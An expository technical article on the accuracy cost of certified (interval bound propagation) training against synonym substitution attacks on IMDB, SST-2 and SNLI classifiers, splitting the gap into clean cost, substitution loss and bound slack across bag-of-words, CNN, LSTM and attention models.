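# The accuracy cost of certified training against synonym substitution on IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI

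## How accuracy is measured when any word may be replaced by a synonym

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Neural networks do this well on ordinary text, but an edit that no reader would care about can change the label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Researchers call a deliberate search for such replacements a synonym substitution attack.

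Certified training is a defence against these attacks. It produces a classifier for which one can prove, on many inputs, that no combination of synonym replacements changes the answer. But such classifiers usually score lower on unaltered text than classifiers trained normally, on unaltered examples only. The size of the drop and the reasons for it depend on the task, what counts as a synonym and how the proof works.

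### Three tasks

IMDB has the longest texts of the three datasets. The official release, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. Each is strongly positive or strongly negative, and the classifier has to tell which. One positive review begins "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie". Reviews can run to hundreds of words, so an attacker has many words to replace.

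The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. To build it, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, extracted 215,154 phrases from these sentences and had three people rate each phrase. The ratings fall into five classes from very negative to very positive. In the positive sentence "I liked every single minute of this film", most of the evidence for the rating is in the word "liked". Dropping the neutral sentences leaves a two-class task with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tasks, calls the two-class task SST-2, but Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, write "SST" for a two-class task with the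 same 1,821 test sentences. Their 67,349 training samples must include phrases, since the treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences.

In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) the input is a pair of sentences. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The given caption is the premise and the new one the hypothesis. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these hypotheses:

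- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment: the premise makes it true)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral: the premise leaves it open)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, 10,000 of them for testing. About 2% of the pairs that several people checked had no majority label, and excluding these leaves the 9,824 test pairs that Jia and colleagues use. They let the attacker change only the hypothesis, which averages 8.3 words, so there are few words to replace, but the label can depend on any of them. Replacing "dogs" with "puppies" would not change the sentiment of a film review, but in a hypothesis it can change the label from entailment to neutral.

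### Substitution sets

A substitution set lists the words that may appear at a given position in a text, including the original word. An allowed variant of the text contains one word from the set for each position, so the number of variants is the product of the set sizes.

Jia and colleagues build their substitution sets from counter-fitted vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Each word gets at most eight neighbours, all within a fixed distance. At test time, a language model removes any neighbour that makes the surrounding text much less probable. This filter is off during training, so the classifier has to withstand all the neighbours. The sets depend only on the original text, unlike in the attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, which recomputed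 the neighbours after every replacement and so could replace a word repeatedly until its meaning was quite different.

With these sets, the median IMDB review has 10^31 allowed variants, and the maximum is 10^271. Just 33 words with eight neighbours each give 9^33, or about 3 × 10^31, variants. A computer that classified a billion variants per second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

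Giving all synonyms the same vector would make a classifier perfectly robust to substitutions but useless for classifying film reviews. Jia and colleagues tried grouping words with their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A budget, which limits how many words may change at once, also keeps the number of variants down. Huang and colleagues take synonym pairs from a paraphrase database, filter them by part of speech and test budgets of one to six words. The SST test sentence with the most variants has 49 at a budget of one, 674 at two and 5,136 at three, few enough to test them all. Jia and colleagues set no budget. Accuracy on short sentences with up to three changes is therefore hard to compare with accuracy on long reviews with unlimited changes,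 even when both are called robustness to synonyms.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still treat a word's nearest neighbours within a set distance as its synonyms, and require the model to give the same answer under every combination of substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025), which deals with large language models, instead takes synonyms from WordNet (a database that groups English words by sense) and adds vector neighbours and specialist word lists.

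Not all of the listed words are really synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) took words that an attack had changed in news texts and compared the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each with WordNet. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense that the word had in its sentence. Another 1.01 were synonyms only in some other sense. For example, "urge" can be a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". About 1.5 were different forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 were none of these. The sets of Jia and colleagues are presumably better than these figures suggest, because they are limited to eight neighbours within a set distance and because WordNet omits words that many readers would accept, but their quality still varies. Their attack turned the Jim Carrey sentence into "Jim Carrey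 stars in this handsome movie", which still sounds like praise, but elsewhere in the same review it replaced "times" with "period", and in another review it replaced "bad" with "wicked". When a model misclassifies a variant like that, it is not always clear that the original label still applies.

### Interval bound propagation

Nobody can test 10^31 variants one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by computing lower and upper limits, layer by layer, for every value the network computes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made it work for training image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and the two 2019 papers applied it to text.

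In a toy example, the text is the single word "good", with vector (1, 0), and its only synonym is "fine", with vector (0.6, 0.4). The classifier adds the two coordinates and predicts "positive" if the score is above 0.8. Both words score 1.0, so the model is robust on this input. IBP first draws the smallest box around the two vectors, in which the first coordinate ranges from 0.6 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.4. Scores within that box range from 0.6 to 1.4. The proof fails because 0.6 is below the threshold, even though the corner with that score, (0.6, 0), is not the vector of either word. With a threshold of 0.5, the proof would have succeeded.

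Each type of layer in a real network has its own rule. For a linear layer, an interval is described by its midpoint m and its half-width r. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b, the output has midpoint Wm + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. In the toy example m = (0.8, 0.2), r = (0.2, 0.2) and both weights are 1, which gives 1.0 ± 0.4 as before. For a function that never falls as its input rises, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the output limits are the function's values at the two input limits. Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and so extended the method to recurrent networks and attention. If the lowest possible score of the correct class in the final layer exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed variant changes the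 answer. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many variants there are.

The network's layers loosen the bounds too, as do the boxes around word vectors. If a hidden layer holds two copies of a number between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary separately, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but the IBP bounds allow it to score 0.6 above, so IBP cannot show that the network is robust. Linear relaxation, which bounds the output by linear functions of the input, usually gives tighter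 bounds but takes more computation.

A plain box also doesn't account for a budget, because it allows every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the box with a region built from the variants with one changed word. They multiply each variant's distance from the original text by the budget and take the region spanned by the resulting points and the original. This region contains every variant within the budget. They pass each corner point through the first layer separately and use intervals only after that. In the toy example the proof would then succeed, because the corner points are "good" and "fine", which both score 1.0.

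### Training on the upper limit

Applied to a normally trained network, IBP usually proves little. Certified training changes the network until the limits are useful. Training of any kind drives down a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Certified training minimises

(1 − k) × normal loss + k × upper limit on the loss

with k between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the loss for an imaginary output in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.

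In the toy example, let the score minus 0.8 be the log-odds of "positive". The text "good" has log-odds of 0.2 and a loss of ln(1 + e^−0.2), about 0.60. At the worst corner of the box the log-odds are −0.2 and the loss is about 0.80. With k = 0.8, the value that Jia and colleagues use on IMDB, the quantity to minimise is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80, or about 0.76. Training can reduce it by raising the score of both words, or by narrowing the box, for example by learning a transformation that brings "good" and "fine" closer together. (In the formula of Huang and colleagues k multiplies the normal loss instead, so their final value of 0.25 gives the upper limit a weight of 0.75.)

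Jia and colleagues start training with each box shrunk towards the original word, then expand it to full size. At a quarter of full size, the box around "good" gives scores from 0.9 to 1.1, so the toy model passes.

Adversarial training, which superficially resembles certified training, searches for a harmful variant of each training example and trains on it. The search may miss a worse variant, so the loss on the one it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing this bound may well reduce the worst-case loss too, but doesn't prove that it has.

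### Four accuracies

All the studies report some selection from four measures, under different names.

| Measure | Share of test examples that the model classifies correctly | Relation to robust accuracy | Name in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | as written | equal or higher | nominal accuracy |
| Attack accuracy | after a particular search for harmful substitutions | upper limit | adversarial accuracy |
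| Robust accuracy | under every allowed substitution | – | oracle accuracy |
| Certified accuracy | under every allowed substitution, with a proof | lower limit | IBP-verified accuracy |

Attack accuracy is a valid upper limit on robust accuracy only if the search stays inside the substitution sets and the percentage covers all test examples, including those the model got wrong before any attack. How close the two are depends on the search. For example, a model classified the SST sentence "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides" as positive. The attack that Huang and colleagues used did not change this prediction, but when they tried every variant, they found that replacing "provides" with "gives" made it negative.

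IMDB reviews have too many variants to test them all, so we can only say that robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues attack with a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 candidate variants of a review and recombines them over 40 rounds. For one of their networks, the attack took more than three hours on 1,000 reviews, while the proofs took five seconds. Because the attack is so slow, their IMDB figures come from a random sample of 1,000 test reviews. At an accuracy near 75%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

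When the number of replaced words is limited, certified accuracy is reported for each limit. *CluCERT* assigns each text a certified radius, the largest number of replaced words for which its guarantee holds, and reports the share of texts whose radius is at least one word, two words and so on. Its guarantees come from randomized smoothing, a majority vote over random alterations of the input, and hold with high probability.

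### Splitting the gap

The distance between what normal training achieves on ordinary text and what certified training can prove has three parts:

normal clean accuracy − certified accuracy = clean cost + substitution loss + bound slack

- Clean cost is the clean accuracy of the normally trained model minus that of the certified-trained model.
- Substitution loss is the clean accuracy of the certified-trained model minus its robust accuracy. These are examples that the model gets right as written and wrong under some allowed replacement.
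- Bound slack is the robust accuracy of the certified-trained model minus its certified accuracy. On these examples the model is robust and the proof fails, as with "good" and "fine".

Clean cost can be measured directly. Calculating substitution loss and slack exactly requires robust accuracy. Without it, they can only be bounded, and slack is at most attack accuracy minus certified accuracy. For the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues on IMDB, the gap of about 15 points consists of roughly 8 points of clean cost, 6 to 7 of substitution loss and at most 0.8 of slack.

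Clean cost depends on which normally trained model serves as the baseline. It reflects the training method if both models have the same architecture, but if the baseline is a much larger pretrained network, it also includes the accuracy lost by choosing a small model. Substitution loss depends on the quality of the synonym sets, and some of it will come from replacements like "wicked" for "bad", where a human reader might also hesitate.

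It is tempting to conclude from a slack of less than one point that loose bounds do little harm. But slack describes the finished model, and by then training has had every opportunity to remove whatever the bounds handle badly. Gowal and colleagues saw this happen with image classifiers. They trained networks with IBP and compared its limits with those of a near-exact solver. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with every pixel free to shift by 8/255 of its range, IBP put the worst-case error rate at no more than 68.44% and the solver at no more than 67.96%. (At 2/255 the two figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, so the slack does not always disappear.)

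Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the narrowest correct output interval divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. They explain that in a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all the routes from a given input to a given output, through the hidden units, have the same sign. Subtracting one copy of a number from another breaks this condition, because one route is positive and the other negative. The condition severely restricts the network. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs that connect them.

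The effect on accuracy was large in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 with shifts of 2/255, IBP training produced a tightness of 0.803 and a clean accuracy of 63.0%, while adversarial training of the same architecture produced 0.001 and 81.2%. Such a difference is included in the clean cost but not in the slack. Some of it was avoidable. SABR, which applies IBP to only a small part of each allowed region during training, reached 75.6% clean accuracy and 57.7% certified accuracy, compared with 51.3% certified accuracy for plain IBP.

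*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) found that training with tighter bounds than IBP's frequently led to lower certified robustness. Tighter bounds should restrict the network less, but *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the result to the way they make the loss jump and fluctuate, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to find good solutions. *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of certified training methods, found that for small perturbations the models with the best certified accuracy were consistently those that training had restricted least, though the pattern was less clear for larger perturbations. These measurements all come from images, where every pixel may move by the same small amount. In text, the boxes are wide for some words and a single point for words without neighbours,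 so the size of the effect may well differ.

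## The first certified models on IMDB film reviews

Jia and colleagues trained the first classifiers that are provably robust to every combination of allowed synonyms in a long review. Their best network provably classifies 74.2% of IMDB test reviews correctly, whichever synonyms an attacker chooses. The same network trained normally gets only 7.9% right when a search algorithm chooses the synonyms. On unaltered reviews, the normally trained network is more accurate, at 89% compared with 81%.

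### Networks and training

All three of their networks start from GloVe vectors, a widely used set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. The counter-fitted vectors serve only to choose the synonyms. A trainable layer transforms each GloVe vector, and the IBP box goes around the transformed vectors of a word and its synonyms. (Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy.) From there the networks differ:

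- The bag-of-words network averages the vectors of all the words in the review, so word order makes no difference.
- The convolutional network (CNN) combines each word with the words next to it, then averages.
- The LSTM, a recurrent network, processes the review one word at a time in both directions, updating a set of stored values at each word, then averages.

A small two-layer network turns the average into a single score.

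Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors have no synonyms under this scheme, so an attacker can't replace them. A classifier could get a high certified accuracy by relying on those words, but that accuracy would be weak evidence of general robustness. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues delete all such words from the reviews. This solves only part of the problem, because 24,389 words inside the vocabulary, almost half of it, have no neighbours either, and the classifier can still rely on them.

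For the other words, the language-model filter scores the passage that extends six words to either side. It rejects a neighbour that makes this passage more than about 150 times less probable (a drop of more than 5 in log-probability).

They compare normal training, data augmentation and certified training. Data augmentation adds four random variants of every review, with each word drawn at random from its substitution set. In certified training, the boxes grow over the first 40 passes through the data (20 for the LSTM), while k rises from zero to 0.8. Each pass takes two to four times as long as in normal training. They left out adversarial training because a search at every training step would have been too slow.

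All three methods use the same learning rate and other main settings, but they don't share a stopping rule. Normal training stops where clean accuracy on a separate set of development reviews is highest, and certified training stops where certified accuracy is highest. The 81% is therefore the clean accuracy of a network selected for its certified accuracy.

### Accuracy under attack

The genetic attack and the proofs gave these results on 1,000 test reviews, in percent:

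| Training | Network | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag-of-words | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Normal | CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Normal | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | Bag-of-words | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Data augmentation | CNN | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Bag-of-words | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Certified | CNN | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

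The abstract of Jia and colleagues' paper exists in two versions with different baseline figures. The one in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, gives 12% for normal training and 41% for data augmentation. The one in the published paper gives 8% and 35%, which match the CNN's 7.9% and 35.2% in the results table. No IMDB result in the tables is close to 12% or 41%, so those figures are probably left over from an earlier draft.

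The certified accuracies in the upper rows are near zero because IBP can prove little about networks that weren't trained for it. The augmented CNN's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, and a stronger attack might well lower the upper bound.

Data augmentation protects against attacks far less than certified training does, although it uses the same substitution sets. It does work against random replacements. According to the notes that Jia and colleagues published with their code, the augmented CNN is about 85% accurate on unaltered development reviews and about 84% on randomly altered ones. An attacker's substitutions are much more harmful than random ones because they all push in the same direction. Suppose that a review has 200 words, that the network averages one number per word, and that every word has one synonym that raises its number by 0.1 and another that lowers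 it by 0.1. If the synonyms are chosen at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the average typically moves by about 0.1/√200, or 0.007. An attacker who always picks the lower one moves it by 0.1, which is 14 times as far. Random sampling will almost never produce that variant. Even with as many as 64 random variants per review, the CNN's accuracy under attack stayed far below that of certified training.

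The averaging step also helps explain why certified accuracy is so close to accuracy under attack for the certified bag-of-words network and CNN. The attacker chooses each word independently, so the lowest possible average of any one coordinate equals the average of each word's lowest value, and IBP adds no looseness at that step. Any looseness must come from the boxes around single words and from the other layers.

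The LSTM does worst under certified training, about 10 points behind the CNN on both measures. Jia and colleagues suggest that IBP's bounds loosen over the LSTM's long chain of calculations. Yet the trained LSTM's certified accuracy is at most 1.7 points below its true robust accuracy, so if loose bounds are the cause, they do most of their harm during training. Jia and colleagues report no clean accuracy for the LSTM, so there is no way to tell how much of the 10-point gap already exists on unaltered reviews.

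Certified accuracy on IMDB also depends on the test set-up. *SAFER* (2020), which proposes a different certification method, reports 79.74% for IBP under its own settings. A later method's score above 74.2% therefore shows an improvement only if it was measured with the same synonyms and reviews.

### Splitting the 15 points

For the CNN, normal clean accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by about 15 points:

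89 − 74.2 = (89 − 81) + (81 − 75.0) + (75.0 − 74.2) = 8 + 6 + 0.8

If the attack missed some harmful variants, up to 0.8 points move from slack to substitution loss.

Jia and colleagues report the two clean accuracies as whole percentages, so the clean cost could be anything from 7 to 9 points. They measured attack and certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews but don't state whether they measured clean accuracy on the same reviews. If they measured it on the whole test set, part of the 6 points could be due to the 1,000 reviews being unusually easy or hard.

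The notes published with the code give all three figures for the certified CNN on a single sample, which allows a rough check of the split. Accuracy is about 80% clean, 73% under attack and 72.5% certified, so the substitution loss is 7 to 7.5 points and the slack is at most 0.5. On the development reviews, clean accuracy is about 88% with normal training and 81% with certified training, a drop of 7 points. The split therefore seems right to within about a point.

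The reviews that make up the substitution loss are mostly ones that the certified CNN found difficult anyway. Jia and colleagues looked at development reviews that a network classified correctly as written and incorrectly after the attack. The certified CNN had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN and 87% for the augmented one. (Certified training may also make a network less confident in general, which would exaggerate the contrast.)

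The attack sometimes fooled the normally trained CNN by changing a couple of words and sometimes by changing many more. In one review it changed 15, including those that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". With the certified CNN, the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. Certified training had almost eliminated the errors that build up from many small shifts, and random augmentation can't prevent those errors.

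Without the language-model filter, the certified CNN's certified accuracy on the development reviews is only about 66%, according to the code notes, some six points lower than on the filtered sample. Training ignores the filter, so some of the 8-point loss in clean accuracy may come from making the network robust to replacements that the test never makes. A network trained on the filtered sets might have had higher clean accuracy, but it would have depended on how one particular language model scores naturalness. Jia and colleagues chose the wider sets to avoid that dependence.

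### Underfitting

Clean cost is the largest of the three parts, and it comes mainly from underfitting rather than poor generalisation. The certified CNN classifies only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, even when they are unaltered. The normally trained CNN does better than that on reviews it was never trained on. The certified CNN's accuracy is another 5 points lower on test reviews.

Jia and colleagues tried the usual remedy for underfitting, a larger network, but their deeper and wider models still underfit. They don't give accuracies for these models, so the extra size may have helped somewhat. They mention three other possible causes: the substitutions add a lot of noise to the data, the training procedure fails to find good weights, or the bounds are too loose. Jia (2020) repeats this list in his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, and leaves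 the question open.

They doubted the noise explanation, since a large enough network should be able to fit noisy data. Their doubt is reasonable, because substitutions would make the training reviews impossible to fit only if a positive and a negative review had a variant in common. The two reviews would need the same length and interchangeable words at every position, which practically never happens with texts this long. The augmented CNN also provides some evidence. It was trained on thousands of randomly altered reviews, and its clean accuracy on the development reviews was only about 3 points below that of normal training, compared with 7 for the certified CNN.

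The substitutions can still reduce accuracy. In one negative review, the attack changed "some of the worst writing" to "some of the toughest writing". A classifier that has to give the same answer to both can't treat "worst" as much stronger evidence than "toughest", so it loses a useful clue, even if its training method has perfect bounds. The classifier could make up for the loss on the training reviews by memorising other details, but these wouldn't help on new reviews.

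### The training schedule

The best evidence that the training procedure matters comes from an experiment with the schedule. Jia and colleagues usually let the boxes and the weight k grow together. They also tried starting with full-size boxes, starting with k at its final value, and both. These are the certified accuracies on 1,000 development reviews, in percent:

| Schedule | Bag-of-words | CNN | LSTM |
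|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and k both grow | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full-size boxes, k grows | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Boxes grow, k fixed | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Full-size boxes, k fixed | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

The bag-of-words network's result ranges from 46.6% to 69.8% depending only on the training schedule, even though all four schedules end with the same loss function, bounds and network. If training always found the best weights, the rows would be identical.

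Full-size boxes seriously harmed the bag-of-words network and the LSTM only when k was still growing. With k fixed from the start, the bag-of-words network lost 2.5 points and the LSTM 0.5, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 reviews. Perhaps training produces weights with very loose bounds while k is close to zero, because the loss hardly penalises them, and then can't tighten the bounds when k rises and the boxes are already large. The CNN fits this explanation less well, since it did slightly worse with k fixed (65.3%) than with k growing (67.6%).

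Keeping k fixed while the boxes grew worked at least as well as the standard schedule for all three networks. The main results use a growing k because earlier experiments had favored it, so the CNN's 74.2% on the test set might have been a little higher with a different schedule.

An artificial task shows the same sensitivity. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, but only after 50 passes of normal training. Without them it got stuck in a poor solution. Since a certified accuracy of 100% implies a clean accuracy of 100%, IBP training did not reduce clean accuracy here. The task is much easier than sentiment classification, though, because the attacker can't change the two words that determine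 the answer.

These experiments report only certified accuracy, so they show that a bad schedule can ruin a network, but they don't show whether a better one would have raised the CNN's clean accuracy from 81% back towards 89%.

### How much the bounds contribute

Loose bounds, the last of the three explanations, account for more of the symptoms. A network under the weight restrictions that Mao and colleagues described would underfit, because the loss penalises weights with loose bounds, including many of those that fit the reviews best. It would also have little slack at the end, as the CNN does.

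This explanation also predicts that extra depth won't help, because in the linear networks that Mao and colleagues analysed, the tightness of the bounds before training falls exponentially with depth. The effect of width is less clear. Extra width also loosens the initial bounds, though more slowly, yet in their image experiments wider networks reached higher certified accuracy while deeper ones didn't. On IMDB, extra width didn't fix the underfitting, but the missing figures make it hard to tell whether the two results conflict.

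Jia and colleagues also varied the final value of k between 0.01 and 1 and plotted each CNN's clean accuracy against its accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy ranged from roughly 78% to 88% and was lower for more robust networks. The 8-point drop in clean accuracy is therefore one position on a curve, and someone less concerned about attacks could choose a smaller drop. The curve doesn't show what causes the trade-off, because we would expect one whether the conflict comes from loose bounds or from the loss of words like "worst" as evidence.

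The bounds and the training procedure overlap as explanations for the underfitting. Looser bounds make the upper limit on the loss larger and harder to reduce, and a careful schedule helps because it keeps the bounds manageable while the network is learning. On the available evidence, the restrictions that IBP imposes are the most likely main cause of the underfitting, and imperfect training makes it worse. Network size and noise seem to matter less.

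Recent work on images indicates how much of the lost accuracy better training might recover. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran an automated search over many settings, including the weight of the normal loss and the length of each training phase. On CIFAR-10 with shifts of 2/255, they improved the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, which mixes IBP with linear relaxation, by nearly 6 points over the best published results. Plain IBP also did better than earlier papers reported, mainly when more of its training went to the normal loss.

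The gains were smaller at the larger shift of 8/255. The search often failed to beat the best known certified accuracies, although it found networks with similar certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this size has stalled. Boxes that contain up to eight synonyms of every word may be closer in difficulty to this larger shift. They also found that moving gradually from normal to certified loss was crucial on images, whereas a fixed k worked just as well in the IMDB experiment. A similar search on IMDB would probably recover some of the 8 points, but the image results are a poor basis for estimating how many.

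Separating the accuracy lost to the bounds from the accuracy lost to the substitutions would require training the same CNN on the same synonym sets without bounds. Adversarial training comes close to this, and later studies made it fast enough for IMDB.

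## Certified models on SNLI sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues repeated their comparison on SNLI, where an attacker can change about eight words instead of hundreds. Their best certified network provably classifies 72.7% of the test pairs correctly, close to the 74.2% on IMDB. But models trained with the other methods are far more accurate under attack here than on film reviews, so certified training offers a smaller advantage.

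Jia and colleagues let the attacker change only the hypothesis, following *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), though their own method could also handle changes to the premise. The genetic attack runs quickly on short texts, so they could attack all 9,824 test pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points.

### Decomposable attention

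The simpler of the two networks is a bag-of-words model. It adds up the word vectors of each sentence separately and passes the two sums to a three-layer network, so it never compares individual words.

Decomposable attention does compare them. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, illustrate the idea with a premise about Bob, who cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. To see that "Bob is awake" follows, it is enough to match "awake" with "cannot sleep". To see that "It is sunny outside" does not, it is enough to match "sunny" with "thunder and lightning". The network works in three steps:

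1. Attend: a small network F transforms every word vector. The match between premise word a and hypothesis word b gets the score F(a) · F(b), the sum of the products of their coordinates. For each word, softmax turns its scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of the other sentence's vectors becomes the word's counterpart.
2. Compare: a second network takes each word together with its counterpart and produces a new vector.
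3. Aggregate: the network adds up the new vectors for each sentence, and a final network chooses the label from the two sums.

Under IBP, each premise word is a single point and each hypothesis word is a box, so every matching score becomes an interval. A hypothesis word has its highest possible weight when its own score is at its upper limit and all competing scores are at their lower limits.

This step can loosen the bounds. Suppose a hypothesis has two words and both scores range from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 1 in some coordinate, their weighted average is exactly 1 whatever the weights are. Interval arithmetic does not account for the weights adding up to 1, so it gives a range of 0.54 to 1.46. The bag-of-words network has no such step, and adding up boxes does not loosen the bounds.

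### Results

These are the results on the full test set, in percent:

| Training | Network | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bag-of-words | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Normal | Attention | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Data augmentation | Bag-of-words | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Data augmentation | Attention | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Certified | Bag-of-words | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| Certified | Attention | 73.7 | 72.4 |

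The bag-of-words network's clean accuracy is 83% with normal training and 79% with certified training. Its gap splits as follows:

83 − 72.7 = (83 − 79) + (79 − 75.0) + (75.0 − 72.7) = 4 + 4 + 2.3

Because of rounding, the drop in clean accuracy could be between 3 and 5 points. This is about half the 8 points that the convolutional network lost on IMDB, but the two figures come from different architectures, and the weight k of the upper limit was 0.5 on SNLI and 0.8 on IMDB. A smaller weight on the worst case would reduce the drop on any dataset.

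The bound slack, at most 2.3 points, is a larger part of the gap than on IMDB. Some of it may be substitution loss that the genetic attack failed to find. A different attack, in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021), doesn't show whether this is so. It left IBP-trained models with 72.1% accuracy (bag-of-words) and 67.9% (attention), below their certified accuracy in the 2019 study. Accuracy under attack can't fall below a valid certified accuracy for the same model, test pairs and substitution sets, so at least one of these must have been different.

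The attention network's certified accuracy is at most 1.3 points below its true robust accuracy, an even smaller gap, although its bounds are looser. With normal training, Parikh and colleagues reached 86.3% with the attention network, well above the bag-of-words network's 83%. After certified training, it does slightly worse than the bag-of-words network under attack and about equally well on certified accuracy.

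Jia and colleagues don't report the certified attention network's clean accuracy, but it must be at least 73.7%, the accuracy under attack. A normally trained reimplementation of decomposable attention scored 84.7% in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018), so the certified network's clean accuracy is at most 11 points below that baseline. If IBP penalises the operations that make attention useful, we would expect a larger drop than the bag-of-words network's 4 points, but the published figures don't show whether there is one.

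### Why random augmentation does well on short texts

On SNLI, data augmentation comes within 6.5 points of certified training in accuracy under attack for the bag-of-words network, and within 2.9 points for the attention network. On IMDB, it was 36 to 40 points behind for the bag-of-words and convolutional networks.

The main reason is probably length. In the 200-word review example, where every word had one harmful and one helpful synonym, the attacker shifted the average 14 times as far as random choices typically did. In an eight-word hypothesis, the attacker shifts it only about 2.8 times (√8) as far as random choices typically do.

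Random sampling also has a realistic chance of finding the worst variant, unlike on long reviews. Each of the eight choices favours the attacker half the time, so one random variant in 256 is the worst. With four random variants for each of the roughly 550,000 training pairs, training would include a worst variant about 8,600 times. Many words in real hypotheses have no neighbours, which makes the worst variant even easier to find.

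Length also helps explain why normally trained networks keep about 40% accuracy under attack on SNLI and less than 10% on IMDB. Alzantot and colleagues saw the same pattern with their original attack, which succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs that their models had classified correctly. They attributed the lower success rate on SNLI to its short hypotheses.

But short texts are safer only if the substitution sets are small. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT, a large network pretrained on general text, considering up to 50 neighbours as substitutes for each word. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing an average of 18.5% of the words, or one or two words in a typical hypothesis.

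An IBP certificate is also less useful on short texts, because robustness can often be checked by running the network on every variant. IBP proves almost nothing about the augmented attention network, whose robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.4% and 70.8%. But if four words in a hypothesis have five options each, there are only 625 variants, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer without special training. Even eight words with nine options each make 43 million variants, which is slow but possible for a small network. A typical IMDB review has too many variants to check this way. On SNLI, IBP therefore mostly saves computing time, except on the longest hypotheses.

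### Substitutions that change the label

All of these accuracies assume that an allowed replacement never changes the correct label. That assumption is less plausible for entailment than for film reviews. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". If "girl" replaces "kid" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral, because the premise does not specify the child's sex. Similarly, in an example from Glockner and colleagues, a couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne.

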